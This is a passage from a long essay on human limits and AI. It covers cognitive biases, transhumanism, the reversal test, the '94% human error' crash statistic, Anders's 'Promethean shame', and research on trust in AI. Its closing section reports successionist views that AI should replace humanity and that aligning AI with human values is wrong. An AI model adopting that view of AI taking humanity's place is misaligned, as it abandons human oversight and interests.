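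Tversky and Kahneman attributed such errors to heuristics, or mental short cuts, which they also called "quite useful". Popular accounts mostly describe the errors and leave out the usefulness. Online lists of cognitive biases now have more than a hundred entries, and a reader could easily take the entries for defects in human thinking.

### When a bias is a good strategy

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that researchers often judge human reasoning by the wrong standard. He calls a strategy ecologically rational if it works well in the environment where people use it, even if it ignores information or breaks a rule of logic. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About 62% of the students in Chicago correctly chose San Diego, but in Munich all of them did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so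 they picked the city they recognised, which worked because people hear more about large cities. The Americans could not use this rule because they had heard of both.

There is a general statistical reason why ignoring information can help. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the predictions are off on average, variance is how much they would change with a different sample of experience, and noise is what nobody could predict. Suppose that, with little experience to learn from, one method has no bias and a variance of 9, while a simpler method has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4. If we ignore noise, the expected squared error is 9 for the unbiased method and 5 for the biased one, so the biased method is better.

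Gigerenzer also showed that some errors disappear when people get information in a different form. In one example, 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, most people guess far too high. The same problem can be stated as counts. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of them test positive, as do about 95 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, which is just under 8%. In experiments, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that presenting problems of this kind as counts raised the share of correct answers from about one in six to nearly half.

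More than half of the answers were still wrong. Kahneman and Tversky replied that several biases survive a change of format. Nobody has found a setting in which it makes sense to reverse a decision about the same 600 people because the outcomes are described as deaths rather than lives saved. A good shortcut can also fail when someone else shapes the environment. Advertisers, for example, pay to make a brand familiar because shoppers tend to choose what they recognise. Ecological rationality therefore gives good reason to reject the claim that every departure from logic is a defect, but it doesn't rule out that some are.

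### Dorobantu and Leo on the value of limits

The theologian Marius Dorobantu goes further in *Cognitive Vulnerability, Artificial Intelligence, and the Image of God in Humans*, arguing that cognitive biases helped make human intelligence what it is, an intelligence for living in relationships. He starts from the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. Different theologians have identified this image with reason, the task of looking after creation, or the capacity for relationships with God and other people. Dorobantu reasons that an AI able to do everything humans do would match them in reason and in carrying out tasks, but could still be utterly unlike them inside. He concludes that the capacity for relationships is the best remaining candidate for the image of God.

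In several of Dorobantu's examples, people relate to others in ways that logic doesn't justify. They believe that others have minds, though nobody can prove it, and they make themselves vulnerable to those they love. Early humans may have seen intentions in thunder and forests because it was safer to imagine an agent than to miss one, and some scholars trace the first religious ideas to this habit. Dorobantu remarks that, if God exists, people may have first discovered him through a systematic error. He suggests that human intelligence is in a "Goldilocks zone", neither too low nor too high for personal relationships.

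Dorobantu uses "bias" too broadly. Other people are built and behave like oneself, so a perfectly rational being would probably also conclude that they have minds. Love isn't a miscalculation either, and someone who learned to read cancer screening results correctly would not love anybody less. Quick guesses about other people's intentions surely helped humans live in groups, but a trait that was essential to a species' development can become dispensable later. Dorobantu's remark that AI has no common sense at all is now out of date, but this hardly weakens his argument, which is about what would remain distinctive about humans if machines could do everything.

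Pope Leo is more concerned with what happens to people who think of themselves as systems. In paragraphs 112 to 122 and 128 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he objects to treating the person as a project to optimise and human limits as defects. He also distinguishes an algorithm's error, which is a fault for somebody to correct, from a person's failure, which can help the person grow. A commentary in the National Catholic Register, *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026), observes that the encyclical emphasises humanism more than Christian revelation, so readers who don't share Leo's faith can weigh this argument too.

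A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug has to face the family, may ask for their forgiveness, and may become more careful and more patient with colleagues who make mistakes. If software had made the error, the hospital would have it patched. The difference must be that the nurse is answerable for the mistake and has to live with it. Learning from errors isn't enough to explain the difference, because developers train AI models by repeatedly correcting their errors.

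The patient would have preferred the right dose, and the nurse's moral growth is a poor reason to leave an avoidable danger in place. Some suffering also teaches nobody anything. The Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals and doesn't withhold treatment so that illness can improve patients' characters. Leo's distinction therefore can't be used to decide which limits to leave alone. It does give people a reason to check, before removing a source of error, whether they would also lose something that performance measures don't record.

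### Puzio on the transhumanist picture of the body

Leo's objection assumes that transhumanists think of people in this way. Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente, concludes from their writings that they do. In *The Future of Humanity*, Puzio (2023) finds that they assume human nature is deficient and describe it in terms that make it look easy to repair. They attribute character, moral choices and happiness to genes or neurons, and they treat the mind as information that a computer could carry. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey compares the body to a house or car in need of work, and the designer Natasha Vita-More calls it a "design object".

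Puzio answers that the effects of genes depend on other molecules and on the environment, and that a brain produces experience only together with a body and its surroundings. She thinks this makes mind uploading implausible. She also cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that technology replaces old vulnerabilities with new ones. An uploaded mind could not die of heart failure, but damaged hardware could still harm it.

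Some of her criticism goes too far. Puzio says that nobody can "rewrite" genes or cut them out, yet she lists gene editing among existing technologies, and in 2023 regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that uses edited cells. Changing a gene can matter a great deal even if that gene doesn't produce a trait on its own. She also says that transhumanists believe in a fixed human nature, but Bostrom has described human nature as "a work-in-progress, a half-baked beginning". Calling it a "work-in-progress" is inconsistent with believing that it is fixed, though "half-baked" supports her charge that transhumanists have a low opinion of people as they are.

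Puzio is much more convincing about the idea of an optimal human. Anyone who wants to improve human beings in general has to decide what counts as normal, deficient and desirable. She finds that transhumanists seldom defend these decisions and usually favor intelligence, youth, health, beauty and productivity. They also pay little attention to relationships and social conditions, although a person's happiness depends heavily on both.

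### The critique from disability studies

Disabled people have long been treated as broken. In *Against Technoableism* (2023), the philosopher Ashley Shew, who is hard of hearing and has a prosthetic leg, named one form of this "technoableism", the belief that technology will fix disabled people and that they should want it to. Shew uses plenty of technology and doesn't object to it as such, but she criticises engineers and journalists for celebrating exoskeletons that let a few paralysed people walk, when many wheelchair users would rather have ramps and wheelchairs that suit them.

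Her criticism fits the social model of disability, which British activists developed in the 1970s. They distinguished an impairment, such as paralysis, from the disadvantages that society adds to it, for instance by building stairs. Outsiders also tend to misjudge disabled people's lives. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that just over half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. If so, an observer can't tell how well someone's life is going from a list of their impairments.

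Better access doesn't relieve chronic pain, though, and many disabled people want treatment as well. So the fact that transhumanists want to end disease isn't enough to support Puzio's charge that they discriminate against sick and disabled people. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg has defended "morphological freedom", a right to change one's own body that includes the right not to change it. This would protect a deaf person from being forced to have an implant, but it would do little about social pressure. If almost everyone else accepted an enhancement, employers and schools might stop making allowances for people who had refused it.

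### Counting the claims in *Homo Deus*

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told millions of readers that organisms are algorithms. A team at the Vienna University of Economics and Business tried to measure how far he endorses this and related ideas in his bestseller *Homo Deus*. *Deconstructing the Transhumanist Narrative*, a master's thesis by Cokyasar (2022), describes the study. The team selected 286 passages about AI, its effects on people, and comparisons between technology and living things. The coders found transhumanist narratives in 223 of these passages and judged whether Harari supported, rejected or only reported each narrative, and whether his tone was optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. The thesis supervisor, Sarah Spiekermann, presented the resulting percentages in her slides *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick* (2022).

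| Narrative | Passages | Harari supports it | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive view of humans | 118 | 75% | 87% |
| Technology as superior or godlike | 60 | 92% | 70% |
| Duty to enhance humans | 40 | 80% | 75% |
| Inevitability | 63 | 81% | 64% |

The coders could assign several narratives to one passage, so the passages add up to more than 223.

In over 80% of the 118 passages about humans, Harari describes people, their institutions or other organisms as algorithms or data-processing systems. Calling people mechanisms is not the same as calling them defective. In one of these passages, he reports the view that evolution "honed" feelings to help animals make the right decisions, which is closer to Gigerenzer's view than to Max More's.

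It is also hard to tell when Harari supports a view, because he often explains views as their supporters would. One passage that the coders classed as reductive begins "From a dataist perspective". Dataism is his name for the belief that everything consists of flows of data. He ends the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms. If he named a source for a view, the coders treated it as reported rather than endorsed. Otherwise, they judged by the context.

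Three people coded the book separately, then discussed their differences and adjusted their codes until they reached at least 80% agreement, so this figure doesn't show how often independent readers would agree. No second coder checked the detailed subcategories, including the one about algorithms. Cokyasar took the categories largely from the literature on transhumanism and an earlier student thesis. She acknowledges that the sample of media was small, with only this book and *iHuman*, a documentary about AI. The coders classed only 11 of 100 passages in the documentary as reductive.

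Spiekermann also openly opposes transhumanism. She co-wrote a newspaper manifesto against it in 2017, and the slides call the picture of humans as computers "simply wrong". People who don't share that commitment should repeat the coding before anyone relies on the exact percentages. It is already fairly clear that Harari often describes people as data processors. A survey would be needed to find out whether his readers came to think less of themselves.

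### The transhumanist replies

Transhumanists can answer that judging a capacity is different from judging a person. A woman who notices that her father's memory is failing doesn't think he is worth less. They add that nature deserves no special deference. Bostrom and Ord point out that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which may have included a capacity for cruelty. Almost everyone approves of improving people's thinking through education, so critics have to explain why a biological method with the same result would be worse.

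Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one of their examples, researchers offered two groups of electricity customers in California the same six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a reliable supply, and the other had a less reliable supply at lower rates. About 60% of those with the reliable supply preferred to keep it, and 6% preferred the less reliable one. Among those with the less reliable supply, 58% preferred to keep it and 6% chose the reliable one.

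Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering intelligence would be harmful too. Most people would say it would, but anyone who thinks both changes are harmful has to believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels of intelligence can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. The burden is therefore on critics of enhancement to explain the coincidence, and if they can't, they probably suffer from status quo bias.

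Bostrom and Ord discuss four explanations that a critic might give:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. They accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body. But modern life requires more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did, and food for a larger brain is no longer scarce.
- The change might cost too much, as switching to metric units might in the United States. They reply that schools and tax codes would have to adapt only once, while the benefits would be permanent.
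- The consequences might be terrible. They might also be wonderful, and a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music.
- A greatly enhanced person might be a different person, so that the original would gain nothing. They reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

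Another thought experiment, the double reversal test, addresses people who still prefer the status quo. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to compensate, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the higher intelligence is good in this case, raising intelligence would also have been good without the poison.

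Philosophers have challenged the reversal test. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, proposes modifying the test and clarifying the burden of proof. Clarke also argues that critics can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Monro (2021), in *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, defends opposition to genetic enhancement against the test. Jacob Nebel has argued that preferring the status quo can be rational. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with slightly better ones; a parent, for example, would not swap a child for a more gifted one.

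The test works best on a quantity that can rise or fall while everything else stays the same. Trustfulness, for example, passes easily because people who trust everyone get cheated and people who trust no one can't cooperate, so a middle level is plausibly best. Dorobantu would have to show that the same is true of intelligence, and so far he has only suggested a "Goldilocks zone". Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and they set aside moral objections that don't depend on consequences. Leo's concern about how people regard themselves is at least partly such an objection.

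The reversal test also shows that someone can favour enhancement without seeing humans as flawed systems. Bostrom and Ord need only claim that more intelligence would be better. They don't have to compare people with a perfect human being, because a person can benefit from a change without being defective.

### The 94 percent statistic

For years, officials in the United States justified the need for self-driving cars by saying that 94% of serious crashes were due to human error. According to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), Elaine Chao, then the Secretary of Transportation, repeated the figure on television in January 2018. Streetsblog also found it on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's web page about automated vehicles, presented as the "critical and tragic fact" behind their potential to save lives.

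The figure comes from a survey of more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the collision. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases and to the vehicle or the surroundings in most of the rest. NHTSA explained that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

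Suppose a driver glances at a phone on a wide, straight road that encourages speeding, and hits a pedestrian who is crossing there because the nearest crossing is half a mile away. The glance would be the critical reason for the crash, but a narrower road, a nearer crossing or automatic brakes might each have prevented the death. So human error could play a part in 94% of crashes, and better roads could still prevent most of them. David Shinar, who worked on an older study that people cite for a similar figure, complained that they cite it for the wrong reason. Visual Expert quotes him explaining that the study identified behaviour that would have prevented the accident "had it been different".

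The survey also can't show how reliable drivers are, because it included only journeys that ended in a crash. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. Anyone who concludes from the survey alone that self-driving cars should replace human drivers repeats the four steps of the flawed-system argument: treating the driver as a component, perfect driving as the optimum, the last lapse before the crash as the defect, and removing the driver as the repair.

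Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, formally asked NHTSA to remove the figure. Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* quotes her calling its continued use "dangerous". NHTSA had removed the line by the end of January 2022. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy explained that her investigators look at the vehicle, the road and the regulators as well as the driver. VICE's *famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* overstates the problem by calling the number "made up", since investigators did collect the data. Officials then presented the last failure before a crash as its whole cause.

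Self-driving cars may still be much safer than human drivers, which researchers can test by comparing crashes per mile on similar roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published such comparisons, in which its cars have far fewer crashes with injuries. Partial automation creates a different problem. In 2026 NTSB investigators found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. Someone who recorded only the last failure before each crash could again blame these crashes on human error, although drivers could hardly have made this error before carmakers automated the steering.

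## Ranking human beings below machines

People can be flawed without being inferior to anything. A forgetful person falls short of a perfect memory even if nothing else has one. To call people inferior, one must also compare them with something else and rank it higher on a single scale. Max More lists many human defects in his letter to Mother Nature, but he compares people only with the improved people he hopes for. Someone could accept every step of the flawed-system argument and still think human beings are the best thing in the known universe.

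### Intelligence as the scale

Rankings of humans against machines usually use intelligence as the scale. Psychologists can reasonably place people on a single scale of intelligence because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Machines don't follow this pattern. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human and can do nothing else, and a model that proves a hard theorem may still fail at an ordinary office task. A single score is therefore much less informative about a machine than about a person.

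A ranking based on several abilities depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 for proving theorems and 2 for comforting the bereaved, while a hospice nurse scores 2 and 9. If theorems get a weight of *w* and comfort gets 1 − *w*, the model's total is 2 + 7*w* and the nurse's is 9 − 7*w*. The model ranks higher if *w* is more than one half, and we can't find out what *w* should be by testing the model or the nurse.

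This defence of human beings would fail if machines became better than people at everything on the list, because they would then rank first whatever the weights. A superintelligence would by definition come close to that for intellectual tasks. The abilities that machines still lack are also becoming fewer, which makes them an unreliable basis for human dignity.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people infer other good qualities from intelligence. In one pilot study, 331 British participants read either that AI would probably exceed the most intelligent human or that it could never be smart in the way people are. They then compared future AI with a human being on a scale from −3 (much less) to +3 (much more). The average rating for intelligence was 1.78 among readers of the first text and −0.78 among readers of the second. For morality,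 the averages were −1.16 and −1.65. Participants therefore rated the more intelligent AI as slightly more moral, though the text had not mentioned morality, but still as much less moral than a human being. They also thought it more dangerous.

### Performing worse and being worth less

To conclude that a machine is worth more than people because it outperforms them at everything, one has to assume that a being's worth rises with its performance. Few people accept the implication that a surgeon is worth more than a hospital porter, or that a woman is worth less after a stroke than before it. Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. He held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as an old taxi can be replaced by a new one, but that a person has dignity and no equivalent.

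The idea that a person's worth depends on performance is tempting because much of life works as if it were true. Employers pay for performance and schools grade it. A translator whose work a model now does for pennies has lost income and standing, and she might understandably feel worth less.

Philosophers who reject Kant often base moral standing on capacities, especially the capacity to suffer. On this view a machine could have moral claims only if it could feel, however intelligent it was, and its claims would not cancel anyone else's. A machine with far richer experiences than any human would be a harder case, since its interests might outweigh ours. Some people who want AI to replace humanity rely on that possibility.

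Experiments suggest that most people already judge moral worth separately from performance. In five studies with 2,129 participants, summarised in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026), Ali Ladak and colleagues found that people showed very little moral concern for AI systems, even ones described as indistinguishable from humans. The researchers suspect that the cause is "substratism", a prejudice against minds made of silicon, although participants may not have believed the description. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), calling an AI sentient raised people's moral consideration for it more than calling it autonomous did.

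The German psychologist William Stern measured people without ranking their worth. In 1912 he proposed dividing a child's mental age by its actual age, a ratio that became known as the intelligence quotient. He also spent years defending the idea of the person against psychologists who dismissed it. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) quotes his son, the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote that Stern had "planted the notion of human dignity firmly and irremovably" in him.

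### Anders and the man who hid his hands

Anders fled Germany in 1933 and spent fourteen years in the United States. In 1942 he visited an exhibition of technology in California with a friend, whom he called T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent, and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed of his hands because they seemed such clumsy, old-fashioned instruments next to the precise machines.

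This is the opening example of "Promethean shame" in Anders's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956 and in English in December 2025. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) describes the shame as a "strange feeling of inadequacy to our own inventions", and the publisher's summary, in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), calls it a "sense of unease". Anders was more specific and wrote that T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made.

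People are often ashamed of things they did not choose, such as a poor family or a birthmark, and nobody chooses to be born. Engineers design every part of a machine for its job, whereas a human body is the product of conception and birth, which nobody planned for any job. A factory can also replace a burnt-out light bulb with another of the same design. Anders called this "industrial Platonism", after Plato's view that particular things perish while their form remains. People cannot be replaced this way because there is no design from which to make another copy. The media scholar Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, quotes Anders's phrase for the resulting feeling, "shame at not being a thing".

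One might expect pride instead, since human beings built the machines, but hardly anyone who visits such an exhibition has built one.

Promethean shame therefore differs from seeing oneself as a flawed system, because a flaw can in principle be repaired. If Anders was right that the shame comes from having been born rather than made, no enhancement could cure it, since even a man with a perfect artificial hand would still have been born.

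Anders also wrote about a "Promethean gap", which readers easily confuse with the shame. It is the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which people could build without being able to picture its effects or mourn hundreds of thousands of dead. Dawsey lists four such gaps. Three are between making and imagining, doing and feeling, and knowledge and conscience. The fourth, between the manufactured device and the human body, is the only one that has much to do with T.'s hands.

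The gap exists whether or not anybody notices it, while shame is something a person feels. Either can occur without the other. An AI developer who is proud of a model but cannot picture what a billion people will do with it has the gap and feels no shame. A chess player can understand exactly what a chess program does and still be ashamed of playing so much worse. Anders's remedy for the gap was for people to stretch their imagination until it caught up with their products, but someone who is ashamed of being human is more likely to want to resemble the product.

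### Anders in Silicon Valley, and his critics

The political theorist Elke Schwarz applied both ideas to AI in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019). She argued that exaggerated claims present intelligent machines as an "incredible miracle" or an "incredible horror", while a superior substitute gradually replaces human beings, reducing them to data components at best and relics at worst. She worries that people's capacity for moral responsibility will waste away, and wants them to exercise their moral imagination and attend to their own responsibility for producing the technology.

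Researchers could test whether moral judgement weakens from disuse. They could ask a parole board that had followed a computer's risk scores for ten years to decide some cases without them, then compare its reasoning with that of a board that had never used them. The link between talk of horror and a loss of responsibility is less convincing. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the machine as an incredible horror and concludes that governments must stop companies from building it, which places the responsibility on human beings.

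Fuchs thinks Promethean shame is "most evident in post-humanist ideology", by which he means Ray Kurzweil's hopes for uploaded minds. He attributes an inferiority complex to Kurzweil and warns that such ideas could easily foster fascism. But Kurzweil's books are cheerful, and wanting more abilities doesn't prove that you are ashamed of the ones you have. Fuchs has a better example in a story Anders told about the Korean War, in which the decision about American intervention was left to a computer. As Fuchs tells it, the machine received only data that "did not offer any resistance to quantification", so deaths and ruined countries became "figures of profit or loss". Whether or not the story is accurate, it illustrates how a machine can rank above people because the scale leaves out whatever the machine cannot handle.

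Dawsey, writing in the socialist magazine *Against the Current*, objects that Anders blames machines for what capitalism does. Anders thought it "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and he was right about the bomb, which would kill both classes. But shame in front of machines doesn't affect everyone equally. A warehouse worker who can't keep up with a conveyor belt feels inadequate to a speed that a manager chose, while the belt's owner has no reason to feel inadequate. Workers who wish for stronger bodies may only want to keep their jobs, and Dawsey also doubts Anders's claim that they wanted to overcome their bodily limits for the sake of the machines.

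RealClearBooks is much more favourable and calls the book more penetrating than anything now being written about AI. It points out that Anders was "no nostalgist", so critics can't dismiss him as wanting the old world back. His evidence is a bigger difficulty. He built a theory of the modern soul on a friend's gesture and some shrewd observations of daily life, and he openly used exaggeration as a method. He also thought that people conceal this shame, as they conceal other kinds. That is plausible, but it allows a defender to count both T.'s embarrassment and another visitor's calm as signs of shame.

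### Admitting that the machine is better

As of 2026, AI outperforms people in much of mathematics and in diagnosing many difficult cases, and a mathematician who admits this is stating a fact. A doctor who refuses to admit it, and won't check a puzzling diagnosis against a system that is right more often, is putting her pride before her patient's health.

The admission turns into shame when it becomes about the person rather than the task. A mathematician who says "I am the wrong kind of thing to do mathematics", rather than "The model found a proof that I couldn't", is much closer to what Anders saw in T. Behaviour may be a better sign of this shame than words. If a doctor notices that the system has overlooked an allergy but keeps quiet because she is only human, she has let a true belief that the system is better on average override good evidence about her patient. Honesty would require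 her to speak up, since even a system that is usually right makes mistakes.

Some people lose their reason to compete when a machine surpasses them, which is different from both shame and simple honesty. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be the best, and that had lost its meaning, but he did not seem to wish he were a machine. Chess players have mostly reacted differently. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a phone can now beat the world champion, but people still follow the championship because they want to see what human players can do. Mathematicians may split in the same way, depending on whether they care more about having a theorem or understanding it.

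An executive who announces that human programmers are obsolete belongs in a separate group. The statement may be accurate, but it is also an advertisement, and it is weak evidence of how the executive feels about being human.

### God, human smallness and advice from machines

If a low opinion of human beings makes people turn to machines, reminding them how small they are should make them trust AI more. Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported this effect in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people, participants prompted to think about God relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters from films and food to mutual funds and dental procedures.

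Karataş and Cutright's explanation for the effect is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. They tested a rival explanation, that God and AI are both mysterious, and found no support for it. They also reported a matching pattern in data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers. In *Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI* (2023), Cutright suggested that "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" might make consumers more open to AI.

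The finding did not replicate well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed and lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five experiments. A correlation of 0.03 means the prompt accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

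Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why the results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the results might depend on whether participants had properly carried out the task meant to make them think of God, or on what they already thought of AI. But showing that the effect appears only among certain people would require a new experiment designed to test for it. The international data can't substitute for that experiment, because countries differ in many ways besides religion. For now, nobody has good evidence that feeling small before God makes people prefer machines.

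Religious people may still consult AI more than others do, for a different reason. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025. Those who prayed and attended services more often asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33.

In the first round, each extra point on a seven-point measure of religious practice was associated with about 0.32 extra points on a similar measure of consulting chatbots. Zheng and colleagues attributed about 0.23 of this to a general habit of seeking moral advice, measured across 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and another 0.07 to seeing chatbots as moral authorities. Intellectual humility was not reliably associated with religious practice.

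The religious participants who asked chatbots also asked other people more, which doesn't suggest that they had given up on human judgement. The survey can't show that religion causes the habit, and its participants were all Americans from one online panel. AI might also influence religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment with 1,400 people in which reading about advances in AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about other scientific advances.

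### Does AI make people value each other less?

People can trust a machine's advice without thinking less of other people. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) directly tested whether machines can lower people's view of others. They expected that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as closer to human. Because people still think it has less of a mind than a person, Kim and McGill expected them to then see people in general as slightly more like machines.

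| Participants | What they saw | What they rated | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | The same robot dancing or doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | Dancing 3.04, parkour 2.64 |
| 451, in two groups | The same videos, with the robot's abilities described as moderate | How far people lack human qualities (1 to 7) | Dancing 3.32, parkour 2.99 |
| | The same videos, with infrared and X-ray vision added | The same | Dancing 2.83, parkour 3.16 |
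| 651 | A therapy AI, a diagnostic AI or a survey program | The same | Therapy 3.12, diagnostic 2.92, survey 2.86 |
| 280 | An article describing AI as good or bad at emotions | How human an average person is (0 to 100) | Good 77.8, bad 83.4 |

The harsh conditions in the first experiment included meal-replacement shakes instead of lunch and wristbands that track a worker's every movement. In the last experiment, participants chose between gift cards after reading about Amazon's treatment of its warehouse staff. About 65% of those who had read that AI was good at emotions chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of the other participants.

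A machine that resembled people lowered their view of others. The robot with X-ray vision reversed this effect, though it should have done the most damage if people devalued each other because machines are superior. The brilliant diagnostic program made no measurable difference. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) therefore advises companies to emphasise what their AI can do that humans can't, which is close to the opposite of what a reader of Anders would recommend.

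The differences are small, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and Kim and McGill measured them minutes after a short video or text. They also asked whether people are cold, mechanical or unsophisticated, not whether they matter. In the first experiment, the two groups viewed humans in general almost equally favourably. In the last experiment, participants rated both people and AI, and on average they still rated people as far more human. The results are therefore better evidence that people blur the line between humans and machines than that they rank humans below machines.

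Other researchers found that people defend the standing of humans after reading about AI. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human. Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro, who ran the experiment, call this the "AI Effect". When machines improve at one ability, people seem to place more weight on others. This could be a way to avoid admitting defeat, or it could be a sensible correction, since logic and calculation were perhaps never what people most valued in each other.

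Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could A Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, conducted six studies with 3,312 people and concluded that thinking about robot workers can make racial and religious differences seem less important. But the Institute for the Future of Work, in a piece of the same title, notes that the countries automating fastest have high levels of prejudice towards outsiders. Jackson and his colleagues suggest that people unite against a robot they can picture taking their jobs, but blame each other when jobs disappear gradually for no obvious reason. If so, a laboratory study that prompts people to think about robots will make automation look better for human solidarity than it is.

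Almost all of this evidence comes from brief encounters, but many people now talk to AI every day. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have designed a randomised trial to follow users of language models over several months and test whether friends and colleagues come to seem less capable or less valuable next to a model that is knowledgeable, efficient and good at responding to emotions. If people who use the models mainly for information came to think less of others, this would suggest that they are comparing humans with a superior performer. If only those who use the models for company did so, Kim and McGill's explanation would fit better.

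## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. This goes further than accepting that machines outperform people at everything. People could accept that and still expect to run their own affairs, just as a patient who knows far less medicine than her surgeon still decides whether to have the operation.

AI could take our place by making the important decisions while people go on living, or people could disappear altogether. Successionists often start with the first and accept the second as a possible consequence. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes them as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. She says they also think it is wrong to align AI with human values,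 because AI could become morally better than people.

### Neighbouring views

Transhumanists usually hope to take part in the future they describe, whereas a successionist doesn't need anyone now alive to survive in any form. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and then said yes. He wanted people to be able to transform their whole bodies, but would rather keep his own body than become a program that simulates him.

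Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children. The best known, the philosopher David Benatar, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and he would prefer humanity to die out. His reasoning applies to any being that can suffer, so it also counts against creating conscious machines. The critic Adam Kirsch describes a "revolt against humanity" in which, according to *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* in The New Atlantis, the views of radical environmentalists and transhumanists converge. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. He is right on the main point, because an Earth with no minds would satisfy Benatar but would be about the worst outcome possible for a successionist.

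People can predict that AI will take over without wanting it to. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought it much better than everybody dying.

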